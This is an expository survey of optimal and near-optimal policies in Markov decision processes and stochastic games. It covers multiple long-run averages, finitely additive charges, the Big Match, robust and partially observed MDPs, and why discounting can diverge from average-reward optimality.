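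A file server illustrates the difference between an expected value and the probability of meeting a threshold. It gives each user a connection of 2,000 kB/s with probability 0.2 and 20 kB/s otherwise. The operator cares about the expected speed, 416 kB/s, while a user who needs at least 1,500 kB/s cares about the 20% chance of getting it.

With several averages there is usually no single best outcome, so a combination of averages is called optimal if none of them can be improved without worsening another. Brázdil and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP, for every optimal combination, there is a policy that attains it, whether the targets apply to expectations or to individual runs. But the policy may need memory, and how much depends on the kind of target.

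Suppose the agent in state 1 can either stay, which gives one unit of a first reward, or move permanently to state 2, where each step gives one unit of a second reward. The goal is an expected average of 0.5 for each reward. The agent can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at the first step, then staying in state 1 forever on heads or moving to state 2 on tails.

No stationary policy comes close to this. If the agent leaves state 1 with any fixed positive probability, it is certain to leave eventually, so its averages are 0 and 1. If it never leaves, they are 1 and 0. To get even 0.4 for both, the agent must randomise and either remember that it has already tossed the coin or use a clock, for example by leaving with probability 1/2 at the first step and probability 0 later. This example refutes an earlier paper's claim that randomised stationary policies can always approximate the optimal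 combinations.

Two memory settings are always enough for expected averages if the agent can also randomise when it updates its memory. In the first setting, the agent moves to regions where it can stay forever, reaching each with the right probability. At a random time it switches to the second setting and follows a stationary policy that takes each action with the right long-run frequency. Brázdil and colleagues find these probabilities and frequencies by solving a system of linear inequalities.

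Now suppose the agent can also return from state 2 to state 1, that it receives nothing when it moves in either direction, and that both averages must be at least 0.5 in the same run. Tossing a coin at the start no longer works, because every run would have one average of 1 and one of 0. The agent has to keep moving between the states, but each move uses a step that could have earned a reward. If it stays for m steps in each state before moving, both averages are m/(2m+2), which is 0.45 for m = 9 and 0.495 for m = 99.

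A randomised stationary policy gets equally close. If the agent moves with probability p in both states, each average is (1−p)/2. Brázdil and colleagues prove that stationary policies can always approximate targets for runs in this way, with no loss in the probability of success. Reaching exactly 0.5, however, requires infinite memory. Any policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0, because the agent either settles in one state or spends a positive share of its steps on moves that yield no reward.

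Staying in each state for 1, 2, 3, … steps on successive visits solves the problem. The moves that earn no reward have density zero, and each new stay becomes negligible relative to the total elapsed time, so both averages converge to 0.5. Doubling the length of the stays, as was possible for the gaps between visits to b, would not work because each average would keep falling back to about 1/3, as in the earlier doubling stream.

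The general proof uses blocks of increasing length, as in Ross's construction for replacement problems. Successive blocks use stationary policies whose action frequencies approach the required ones. Because every run has to meet the targets here, Brázdil and colleagues also keep the probability that block i goes badly to at most 1/2ⁱ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many blocks go badly.

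### Competing averages with upper limits

The previous targets apply to the liminf of each average. With the limsup, an agent can appear to achieve two conflicting goals completely. Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions, one giving a unit of the first reward and the other a unit of the second. The two running averages always add up to 1, so their liminfs can't add up to more than 1, but their limsups can both be 1.

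The agent takes one step and then switches actions from block to block, using the earlier pattern in which block k lasts k times as long as everything before it. After block 9, at step 3,628,800, one average is at least 0.9. After block 10, at step 39,916,800, the other is at least 0.909 and the first has fallen below 0.1. Both averages repeatedly get arbitrarily close to 1, but never at the same time.

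A policy with finite memory can't produce these swings, because its averages converge with probability one to limits that add up to 1. *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) gives a version with costs. One action has costs of 9 and 1, the other 1 and 9, and the agent tries to minimise the larger of the two average costs' lower limits. With finite memory it can't get below 5. It can get down to 2 by alternately taking the second action until the first average cost is at most 2 and the first action until the second average cost is at most 2.

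Each of these phases makes the run about seven times as long, since the share of steps with the higher cost has to fall from 7/8 to 1/8. If the agent also lowers the threshold gradually from 2 towards 1, both lower limits are 1, the lowest possible cost.

*The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012) uses such a policy for any number of averages defined by upper limits, even against an opponent. The agent plays for one average until that average is very close to its target, then plays for the next, and continues forever.

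### Half discounted, half average

With a duty or several averages, some policy still attained the optimum, but this is no longer true if we combine a discounted score and an average into a single number. Flesch and colleagues show this with the two-state problem from the beginning, in which staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1, leaving gives 0, and every step in state 2 gives 3/2.

Suppose half of the agent's score is the long-run average and the other half is the discounted score with β = 1/2, which gives the steps weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. If the agent leaves at step n, its average is 3/2. Its discounted score is

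(1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹) + 0 + (3/2)(1/2ⁿ) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹,

where the three terms come from the steps before leaving, the step of leaving and the steps after it. The combined score is therefore 5/4 − 1/2ⁿ⁺².

| Step at which the agent leaves | Discounted score | Average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 1.1875 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 1.5 | 1.242 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 1.5 | 1.2498 |
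| never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving later is always better, but never leaving is worse than leaving at any time. The value is 5/4, and no policy attains it. A randomised policy's score is a weighted average of the scores in the last column (extended to all n), which are all below 5/4.

The discounted half of the score is highest if the agent never leaves, and the average half is highest if it leaves at any time. If the agent leaves very late, it maximizes the average half and loses almost nothing from the discounted half, but the loss is never exactly zero.

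Reducing the weight on the average doesn't remove the problem. With a weight of 1/1000 on the average and 999/1000 on the discounted score, the value is 1.0005, but never leaving scores 1, and leaving at any time also scores less than the value. The problem disappears only if the discount factor is at least 2/3, because staying then no longer improves the discounted score, and leaving at once is optimal for both the average and the discounted score.

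Randomised stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to the value. If the agent leaves with probability p at each step, its combined score is 5/4 − p/(4(1+p)), or about 1.2475 for p = 0.01. The two deterministic stationary policies score only 1.125 and 1.

Flesch and colleagues point out that a finite MDP always has an optimal policy if the score is just a weighted sum of the rewards at individual steps, with fixed weights that add up to 1, as in discounting. For no optimal policy to exist here, part of the score must give every individual step a weight of zero.

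### Finitely additive measures on the steps

We can describe long-run scores by the weight they give to sets of steps. A finitely additive measure, or charge, gives every set of steps a weight between 0 and 1, and gives the set of all steps weight 1. If two sets have no steps in common, the weight of their union is the sum of their weights. The same then holds for any finite number of disjoint sets, but it need not hold for infinitely many.

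An ordinary probability measure must also be additive over infinitely many disjoint sets, so it can't give every step a weight of 0, because the weights would then add up to 0 instead of 1. A charge can, and is then called diffuse. If all rewards are 0 or 1, a stream's score is the weight of the set of steps with reward 1. For other bounded streams, the score is the weighted average of the expected rewards under the charge.

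Long-run averages correspond to frequency charges, which give a set of steps its limiting share of all steps when that limit exists. The even steps, for example, have weight 1/2. Frequency charges also give a weight to sets whose share never settles, such as the set formed by taking every other block of steps when each block is twice as long as the one before. The proof that such charges exist uses the axiom of choice, and no explicit formula defines one.

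Neyman's theorem gives an optimal stationary policy for all diffuse charges that satisfy the time value of money principle. For a charge, this principle means that the weight of each set lies between the liminf and the limsup of the set's share of the first n steps.

Flesch and colleagues drop this requirement in their even-or-odd problem. At each odd step the agent is in state 1 and picks one of two actions, which we can call "now" and "later". "Now" gives a reward of 1 at that step and 0 at the next, while "later" gives 0 and then 1. The agent then returns to state 1. Under the ordinary average every policy scores 1/2, so all are optimal.

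With a different charge, the agent may need memory. Suppose the sets of steps 1, 5, 9, … and 4, 8, 12, … each have weight 1/2. An agent that alternates between "now" and "later" receives a reward of 1 at all of these steps, so it scores 1. If it instead picks "now" with a fixed probability q, its expected reward is q at the steps in the first set and 1 − q at those in the second, so it scores 1/2 whatever q is.

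### A value of 1 that no policy attains

For their main result, Flesch and colleagues combine two charges, here called the odd charge and the even charge, with half the weight on each. The odd charge measures a set's long-run share of the odd steps. The even charge gives weight 1 to the set of multiples of 2, the set of multiples of 4, and so on for every power of 2.

No ordinary probability measure could replace the even charge, because these sets shrink and no step belongs to all of them, so their weights under such a measure would have to tend to 0. To construct the even charge, Flesch and colleagues start with a sequence of charges, the n-th of which measures the fraction of the multiples of 2ⁿ that lie in a set. They then take an accumulation point of this sequence, which is a charge such that, for any finite list of sets, infinitely many charges in the sequence assign weights as close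 to its own as we like.

To score 1, the agent would need a full score from both charges. The odd charge rewards it for picking "now" almost always. The even charge requires it to pick "later" just before almost all multiples of some high power of 2, which it can do by picking "later" at very few odd steps. If it picks "later" just before every multiple of 2ⁿ and "now" at all other odd steps, it gets 1 from the even charge and 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ from the odd charge, for a total score of 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

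| The agent picks "later" just before | Score from the odd charge | Score from the even charge | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| every multiple of 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| every multiple of 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| every multiple of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| every multiple of 1,024 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.999 |
| no step | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores show that the value is 1. As n grows, the policies converge to "always now", where the score drops to 0.5.

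To see that no policy scores 1, suppose that one does, and consider the set of steps at which its expected reward is above 1/2. Both charges must give this set weight 1, since otherwise the policy would score below 1. Because the even charge is an accumulation point, the set must contain a positive share of the multiples of 2ⁿ for some n, for example at least 90% of the multiples of 1,024.

The expected rewards at an odd step and the following even step always sum to 1, so they can't both be above 1/2. The set therefore excludes the odd step before each multiple it contains. In the example, these excluded steps make up at least 0.9/512, or about 0.18%, of all odd steps. The odd charge then gives the set a weight below 1, which is a contradiction. The argument uses only expected rewards, so it also applies to randomised and history-dependent policies.

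Stationary policies fall far short of the value. An agent that picks "now" with a fixed probability q has an expected reward of q at every odd step and 1 − q at every even step, so its total score is always 1/2. To score 0.999, the agent needs to know when the next multiple of 1,024 is due, and it can track this with a clock or a counter that restarts every 1,024 steps.

The example violates the time value of money principle, because paying a stream's rewards earlier can lower its score. The multiples of 1,024 make up less than 0.1% of all steps, but their total weight is 1/2, so a stream that pays 1 at each of these steps and 0 otherwise scores 1/2. Moving every payment two steps earlier never lowers the running total and sometimes raises it. But the payments then fall on even steps that are not multiples of 4, to which both charges give weight 0, so the score drops to 0.

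## Opponents and hidden states

The Derman–Strauch theorem shows that an agent maximizing expected average reward needs no memory beyond a clock. The theorem no longer applies if an opponent reacts to the agent or if the agent can't see the state. In those cases, a clock may be useless unless the agent also keeps some record of the past.

### The Big Match

A stochastic game is an MDP with a second player. At each step both players pick an action, and the reward and next state depend on both. In the zero-sum games discussed here, the opponent tries to minimize the agent's average reward. Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and in 1957 Gillette published the example now called the Big Match.

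At each step the opponent picks 0 or 1. At the same time, the agent decides whether to continue or stop.

- If the agent continues, its reward is the opponent's number. Both players then see what the other did, and the game goes on.
- If the agent stops, its reward is 1 minus the opponent's number, at that step and at every later step.

The agent therefore wants to stop when the opponent picks 0, because it then gets a reward of 1 forever. If it stops when the opponent picks 1, it gets 0 forever.

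A policy guarantees an average of x if it earns at least x against every opponent. No policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent can toss a fair coin at every step. The agent's expected reward is then 1/2 at each step, whether it stops or not.

No stationary policy guarantees the agent an average reward above 0. If the agent never stops, the opponent can always pick 0, which gives the agent 0 at every step. If the agent stops with a fixed positive probability at each step, the opponent can always pick 1, and the agent is certain to stop eventually and get 0 from then on.

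A clock doesn't help the agent, because the opponent can pick 1 until the probability that the agent stops at some later step is below 1%, and pick 0 from then on. If the agent stops while the opponent is picking 1, it gets 0 for ever. If it stops later, it gets 1 for ever, but the probability of this is below 1%. If it never stops, its average is 0. Its expected average is therefore below 0.01, and the opponent can replace 1% with any smaller positive number.

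Remembering the opponent's picks can help because those picks may reveal what it will do next. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin once and repeats the result forever. An agent that remembers the first pick can stop after a 0 and continue after a 1, so it averages 1. A Markov policy averages only 1/2, because its chance of ever stopping is the same whichever number the opponent repeats.

### Letting the opponent's record decide

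Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that the agent can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as it likes by keeping track of the opponent's picks. Let the lead m be the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. The agent fixes a whole number N in advance and stops with probability

1/(m + N + 1)².

If the opponent has mostly picked 1, the agent has earned good rewards and rarely stops. If the opponent has mostly picked 0, the agent has earned little, but stopping has become more attractive, so the agent is more likely to stop. When the lead reaches −N, it stops with certainty.

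The following table shows a run with N = 3.

| Step | Lead | Chance of stopping if still playing | Opponent picks | Overall chance of stopping at this step | Reward after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1/9 | 0 | 0.104 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.208 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1/9 | 0 | 0.069 | 1 |
| 5 | −2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.139 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.417 | 0 |

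The agent ends up with a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.063 + 0.104 + 0.069 + 0.139 = 0.375. This equals N/(2(N+1)) for N = 3, the long-run average reward that the policy guarantees.

Renault (2015), in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proves that for any opponent and any number of steps T, the expected average over the first T steps is at least

N/(2(N+1)) − N/(2T).

The long-run guarantee is 0.45 with N = 9 and 0.495 with N = 99. The guarantee takes longer to approach its long-run value when N is larger. With N = 99, the second term falls below 0.005 only after 99 × 100 = 9,900 steps.

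The proof has two parts. First, if the agent is still playing, the lead can't have fallen below −N, so the opponent has picked 1 nearly half the time or more. The agent's average so far is therefore close to 1/2 or higher.

Second, the opponent can't make the agent stop at the wrong moments too often. Write g(N) for N/(2(N+1)). After a 0, the agent continues as if it had started with N − 1, and after a 1, as if it had started with N + 1. The stopping probabilities are chosen so that

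- if the opponent picks 0, 1/(N+1)² + (1 − 1/(N+1)²) g(N−1) = g(N), and
- if the opponent picks 1, (1 − 1/(N+1)²) g(N+1) = g(N).

Neither pick lowers the agent's prospects below g(N). Therefore, if we count a game still in progress as worth 1/2, the game's expected worth is at least g(N) at every step.

An opponent that always picks 1 does worse than the one in the table. The agent's chances of stopping are then 1/16, 1/25, 1/36 and so on, the same as the risks of ruin in Ross's gambling problem. The agent has a 3/4 chance of never stopping, in which case its average reward is 1.

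Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman point out in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* that the result seems to conflict with the principle of sunk cost, because the agent's opportunities from any step on are the same whatever the opponent has picked so far. The past still matters because, if a policy ignores it, the opponent can work out the stopping probabilities in advance and exploit them. When the probabilities depend on the opponent's picks, the opponent can lower the agent's current rewards only by making a favourable stop more likely.

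The agent needs to see these picks. Renault notes that if it can't, the value of the game over any fixed number of steps is still 1/2, but no single policy gets close to 1/2 in all sufficiently long games.

### Why no policy guarantees exactly 1/2

Suppose the opponent picks 0 at every step. If the agent never stops, its average is 0. Otherwise, there is a first step at which it stops with positive probability p. The opponent can instead pick 1 at that step and toss a fair coin at every later step. The agent then gets 0 forever with probability p and otherwise averages 1/2, so its expected average is (1 − p)/2. The opponent can therefore keep the expected average of any policy below 1/2.

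The agent can guarantee exactly 1/2 if it knows how long the game will last. Hansen and colleagues give a rule that achieves this, which is to stop with probability 1/(k+1) when k steps remain. At the first step, the agent stops with probability 1/2 in a one-step game but 1/100 in a 99-step game, so no single policy can be optimal for every length.

Blackwell and Ferguson's guarantee also covers only averages that start at step 1. Suppose N = 9 and the opponent picks 1 for a million steps, then 0 for a thousand. The lead is so large that the agent almost never stops, so it will probably get 0 throughout the last thousand steps. Its overall average is still about 0.999. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) shows that no policy in the Big Match is nearly optimal over every sufficiently long stretch, wherever it begins.

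### From the Big Match to all finite games

Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value in the same sense as the Big Match. For any ε > 0, each player has a strategy that comes within ε of the value in all sufficiently long games.

Under their policy, as Renault describes it, the agent plays each step as if it were maximising a discounted score, but it raises the discount factor β after high rewards and lowers it after low ones. A higher β makes the agent more patient, and a lower β gives more weight to the near future. In the Big Match, the discount-optimal policy stops with probability (1−β)/(2−β) at each step, or about 1% for β = 0.99. A more patient agent therefore stops less often, as Blackwell and Ferguson's agent does after a run of 1s. If β were fixed, the policy would be stationary and would guarantee an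 average of only 0.

In games where the players' interests aren't directly opposed, the corresponding question is only partly settled. Neyman notes that Vieille proved in 2000 that a suitable equilibrium exists for two players, but that the general case is still open.

### A clock and one bit

The lead in Blackwell and Ferguson's policy can take infinitely many values, so the agent needs unlimited memory to record it. In the Big Match, a policy with finite memory and no clock guarantees nothing, and neither does a policy with only a clock. Hansen and colleagues solved the open problem of whether the two together are enough by showing that a clock and one bit of memory suffice for near-optimal play.

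Their policy divides the game into blocks. We can imagine that the agent secretly chooses a step at the start of each block at which it might stop, most likely one near the end. Until then, it checks some of the opponent's picks at random. It stops at the secret step only if every pick it has checked was a 0. The bit records whether a check has found a 1. The agent doesn't have to remember the secret step, because it can use the clock to work out the probability of stopping at each step.

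For example, suppose a block lasts 50 steps and the agent checks each pick with probability 0.19. With the stopping probabilities that Hansen and colleagues use, the agent has a 99.5% chance of stopping during the block if the opponent always picks 0, and a 0.6% chance if the opponent always picks 1.

Block length grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the block number, so the expected losses from stopping at the wrong time have a finite sum. But if the opponent picks 0 too often in a lasting share of the blocks, the expected gains from stopping at the right time have an infinite sum. The agent's total gain is bounded, so the opponent can't keep picking 0 that often without the agent stopping.

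The construction is designed for a proof rather than practical use. If its parameter ε is 0.1, the agent has to continue for about the first 10²³ steps whatever the opponent does, and the proof guarantees a long-run average of only 0.3.

The agent must also update the bit at random and keep it hidden from the opponent. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that if the opponent can see the agent's memory, no finite number of settings guarantees more than a negligible average in the Big Match, even with a clock, but a number of settings that grows like log n over n steps is enough.

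Hansen and colleagues cite a theorem by Levy, which shows that the agent can still play near-optimally if it learns of the opponent's picks after a delay of order n/(log n)² at step n. At step one million, this is about 5,000 steps. If the delay grows faster than n/log log n, the agent can again guarantee nothing.

*Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2021) extends the result to all games with only one state that the players can leave. A clock and three memory settings are enough for these games. The three authors' first paper lists the main open problem as whether a clock and finite memory are enough for stochastic games in general.

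Visiting a set of goal states infinitely often requires the same memory with an opponent as without one. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024) proves that a clock and one bit are enough for near-optimal play. It also gives a finite game in which neither a clock nor finite memory alone is enough.

### When nature chooses the probabilities

An opponent can also represent uncertainty about the model. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities belong to some set. A policy's score is its average reward under the worst probabilities in that set, as if an opponent had picked them after seeing the policy. Unlike the opponent in the Big Match, this one usually has to keep the same probabilities for the whole run.

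In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) study robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions. They find that the existence of an optimal policy depends on whether the uncertainty about one action is linked to the uncertainty about another.

Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments, and a separate trial has estimated a range for the success rate of each. The true rate of one treatment could be anywhere in its range, whatever the rate of the other. The uncertainty is called sa-rectangular when it is independent across state-action pairs in this way. If instead the patient has one of two strains of a disease, and each treatment works best against a different strain, the two success rates are linked. The uncertainty is called s-rectangular if such links exist only between actions in the same state.

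For sa-rectangular uncertainty with a compact set of probabilities, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal among all policies. The same policy is optimal for the liminf and the limsup, and for expected averages and averages along each run. Letting nature change the probabilities in response to the past doesn't lower the value.

The proof begins with sets that have finitely many extreme points. The problem is then equivalent to a finite game in which the players take turns, with nature choosing after it sees the action. Liggett and Lippman proved that such games have an optimal deterministic stationary policy. For a general compact set, Grand-Clément and colleagues choose nearly worst-case probabilities for each of the finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Restricting nature to mixtures of these probabilities changes each policy's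 worst-case average by at most ε.

Nature may have no optimal choice. In one of their examples, the agent has a single action, and nature picks the probability α of leaving a waiting state. With the least favourable split, the agent moves from there to a state with reward −1 with probability α(1−α), and to a state with reward 0 with probability α². For α > 0, its average reward is −(1−α), which approaches −1 as α shrinks, but at α = 0 the average is 0. This is the p-against-p² problem with nature optimising instead of the agent.

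Blackwell optimality is also harder to achieve than in an ordinary finite MDP. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct an sa-rectangular problem in which the worst-case discounted scores of two actions cross infinitely often as β tends to 1, so neither action stays optimal. This can't happen with commonly used uncertainty sets, such as those based on standard distances between probability distributions.

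### Linked uncertainty

With s-rectangular uncertainty, an optimal policy may not exist even if nature's options form a line segment. In another example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, nature fixes a number p between 0 and 1, and the agent starts in a state with reward 0. The agent has two actions, which we can call "wait" and "act".

- If it waits, it moves to a good state with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays where it is.
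- If it acts, it moves to the good state with probability p and to a bad state with probability 1 − p.

The good state gives a reward of 1 forever, and the bad state gives 0. An agent that never acts gets no reward if p = 1, because it never leaves the starting state. An agent that acts with probability 0.01 at each step averages at least 0.99, with the worst case at p = 0. An agent with a clock can wait 99 steps and then act. It reaches the bad state with probability p⁹⁹(1 − p), at most 0.0037.

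The value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it. If the agent ever acts with positive probability, it has some chance of reaching the bad state for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

In other s-rectangular problems an optimal policy exists but needs a clock. Grand-Clément and colleagues turn the Big Match into a robust MDP by letting nature choose a fixed probability p of picking 1. The agent tosses a fair coin at the first step, stops on heads, and continues for ever on tails. If it stops, it gets 1 for ever with probability 1 − p, and if it continues, it averages p. Its expected average is

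1/2 × (1 − p) + 1/2 × p = 1/2

for every p. Stationary policies still guarantee 0, since nature needs only p = 0 or p = 1 to defeat them.

This policy is worthless in the original Big Match, where the opponent can pick 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. Whether the agent needs a clock or a record of the past therefore depends on whether nature can change its choice during the run. Under discounting, the value is the same whether or not nature can do so, as Grand-Clément and colleagues show for convex compact s-rectangular sets.

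### States the agent can't see

In a partially observed MDP, the agent sees only signals that depend on the state. It can summarise everything it has seen and done in a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, which it updates after every signal. If we treat beliefs as states, we get an ordinary MDP, but usually one with infinitely many states, so the theorem for finite MDPs no longer applies.

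Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, each with probability 1/2. At each step, the agent can listen, which gives a reward of 0 and a signal that points to the correct door with probability 0.8. It can also open a door, but only once. If the prize is there, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise, it gets 0.

Each signal multiplies the odds in favour of the door it points to by 4. If one door is k signals ahead, the agent's belief that the prize is behind it is 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1).

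| Lead at which the agent opens the door | Average reward | Expected steps spent listening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 16.7 |

Listening for a finite time does not lower the long-run average reward, so it is always better to wait for a larger lead of one signal over the other before opening a door. But an agent that never opens a door gets 0. The value is 1, and no policy attains it. The problem has only two doors, three actions and two signals, but it is equivalent to the stopping problem because the agent's possible beliefs act as infinitely many states.

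A policy that is stationary in beliefs still depends on the past, because the agent works out its belief from earlier signals. A stationary policy that uses only the latest signal averages at most 0.8. But the agent doesn't need to keep the whole record to do well. To wait for a lead of 5, it only has to remember the current lead, a number from −5 to 5.

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite partially observed MDP has a long-run value. The best expected average over n steps converges as n grows, and for every ε > 0 a single policy is ε-optimal for all sufficiently large n. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, prove that finite memory is enough to get arbitrarily close to this value. (POMDP is the usual abbreviation for a partially observed MDP.)

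However, computing the value can be impossible. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They apply this result to partially observed MDPs with several kinds of long-run objective.

No algorithm can always tell whether the value of an average-reward problem with hidden states exceeds 1/2, even when the agent gets no signals. In one class of such problems, the agent chooses any finite sequence of actions, which changes the hidden state at random, and then commits. If the hidden state is a goal state when it commits, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise 0. Its expected average reward is the probability that the sequence leads to a goal state, so the value exceeds 1/2 exactly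 when some sequence succeeds with probability above 1/2. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is a known undecidable problem about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that the decision problem for long-run averages is recursively enumerable complete. A computer can confirm that the value exceeds a threshold by trying larger and larger finite-memory policies, because each one produces a finite Markov chain whose average it can calculate. If the value doesn't exceed the threshold, the search may never end, and no algorithm can identify every such case.

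With both an opponent and a hidden state, a long-run value may not even exist. Renault's notes include a stochastic game with a hidden state and no limit value.

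## Why discounting, however patient, can choose wrongly

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* notes that every Blackwell-optimal policy in a finite problem is also average-optimal. An agent can therefore maximise its long-run average in a finite problem by maximising a discounted score with a discount factor close enough to 1. In some infinite problems, however, the discount-optimal policy has the worst possible average for every discount factor. This failure matters because discounting would be even more useful in infinite problems, where a discount-optimal policy often exists even if no average-optimal one does.

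### Ross's counterexample

In his 1967 report, Ross showed that discount-optimal policies may not even come close to the lowest average cost as β tends to 1. In his example, each step costs 1 until the agent chooses to leave. If it leaves after n steps, the next n steps are free, and every step after that costs 2.

The average cost is 1 if the agent never leaves and 2 if it leaves at any time. Never leaving is therefore average-optimal, and it is a deterministic stationary policy.

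The total discounted cost of never leaving is 1/(1−β). If the agent leaves after n steps, the total is

(1 − βⁿ + 2β²ⁿ)/(1−β).

With x = βⁿ, the numerator is 1 − x + 2x², which has a minimum of 7/8 at x = 1/4. A discounting agent therefore leaves when βⁿ is close to 1/4, which reduces its discounted cost by about an eighth.

| Discount factor | Steps before leaving | Discounted cost | Discounted cost of never leaving | Step at which total undiscounted costs are equal |
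|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 8.75 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 138 | 87.5 | 100 | 414 |
| 0.999 | 1,386 | 875 | 1,000 | 4,158 |
| 0.9999 | 13,862 | 8,750 | 10,000 | 41,586 |

In every row the agent ends up with an average cost of 2. A more patient agent leaves later and stays ahead for longer, but after step 3n its total cost is higher than if it had never left.

Patience doesn't help because the agent can choose a free period that suits its discount factor. When βⁿ = 1/4, the free steps carry 3/16 of the total discount weight and the steps after them carry 1/16. Leaving gains 1 per step during the free period and loses 1 per step afterwards, for a net gain of 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8. These weights are the same for every β, because n grows as β approaches 1.

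In the earlier stopping problem, the discount-optimal policies have averages close to the value, but they converge to "never stop", which has an average of 0. Here they converge to "never leave", which is average-optimal, but each discount-optimal policy has an average cost of 2.

### Discounted scores of a single stream

For a fixed stream of rewards, discounting can't be this far from the average. The discounted score is a weighted mean of the running averages, so for any bounded stream

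liminf of running averages ≤ liminf of discounted scores ≤ limsup of discounted scores ≤ limsup of running averages,

where the discounted scores are taken as β tends to 1. This is the Tauberian inequality. Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010), in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*, trace it to Hardy and Littlewood, who also proved in 1914 that if the discounted scores converge, so do the running averages, and to the same limit.

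The inequalities can be strict if the running averages don't converge. For β = 0.99, a discounted score puts about 96% of its weight on the averages over the first n steps with n between 10 and 500. Discounting therefore smooths out swings in the running average. For example, the running averages of the doubling stream keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Its discounted scores also swing forever, but for β near 1 they stay within about 0.003 of 1/2.

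### Blackwell optimal but not average-optimal

In Ross's problem, the best time to leave depends on β, so no policy is Blackwell optimal, meaning optimal for all β near 1. Even when a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, it may not be average-optimal. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

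A simple problem built from the doubling stream has this property. At the first step, the agent chooses between the doubling stream and a reward of 0.4 at every step, and it makes no choices after that. The state records the agent's position in the stream, so there are infinitely many states.

The stream has a discounted score above 0.49 for every discount factor β, so choosing it over the constant 0.4 is Blackwell optimal. But its average reward, defined as a liminf, is 1/3, so the constant 0.4 is the average-optimal choice.

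Using the limsup instead doesn't solve the problem. A constant reward of 0.6 has a higher discounted score than the stream for every β near 1, but the stream has the higher limsup average, 2/3. If the constant reward is exactly 0.5, no policy is Blackwell optimal, because the better choice changes roughly every time 1−β is halved.

A Blackwell-optimal policy can fail in this way only if its running averages don't converge. If they converge, the policy is average-optimal by the same comparison as in the proof for finite problems.

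In a later paper, *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, Flynn also considers Veinott's criterion, which averages the expected total rewards over longer and longer horizons. Denardo, Miller and Lippman had shown that Blackwell's and Veinott's approaches are equivalent for finite problems. Flynn shows that this equivalence, too, can fail with infinitely many states.

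### Why the inequality doesn't extend to optimal values

In Ross's problem, the average cost of every run converges to 1 or 2. As the discount factor approaches 1, each run's discounted cost per step converges to the same number as its average cost, but the optimal discounted cost per step tends to 7/8, which is below the average cost of every run.

This happens because the inequality describes one stream as β tends to 1, whereas the optimal discounted cost uses a different stream for each β. The optimal finite-horizon cost likewise uses a different stream for each horizon. An agent that knows the process will last 2n steps can leave after n steps and incur no cost for the rest, so its average cost is 1/2. The lowest cost per step is 1/2 over long finite horizons, 7/8 under discounting as β tends to 1, and 1 over an infinite run.

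These three numbers can only occur in this order. Renault (2008) notes in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* that, for rewards, the limsup of the optimal discounted values can't exceed the limsup of the optimal finite-horizon values, because a discounted score is a weighted average of running averages, and each of those is at most the best average for its horizon.

Oliu Barton and Vigeral describe a similar problem in continuous time. A vehicle starts at rest at position 0 and can accelerate but not brake. It incurs a cost of 1 per unit of time except between positions 1 and 2. Since it never slows down, it takes at least as long to reach position 1 as to get from there to position 2. The lowest average cost over a known horizon tends to 1/2, and the optimal discounted cost tends to 3/4. Over an infinite run, the average cost is 1 however the vehicle accelerates.

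They credit Lehrer and Sorin with the first example in which the two limits exist and differ, although Ross's problem also has this property.

### Uniform convergence

In *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (1992), Lehrer and Sorin proved that if the optimal discounted value converges uniformly over starting states as β tends to 1, then the optimal average over n steps converges uniformly to the same limit as n grows. They also proved the converse.

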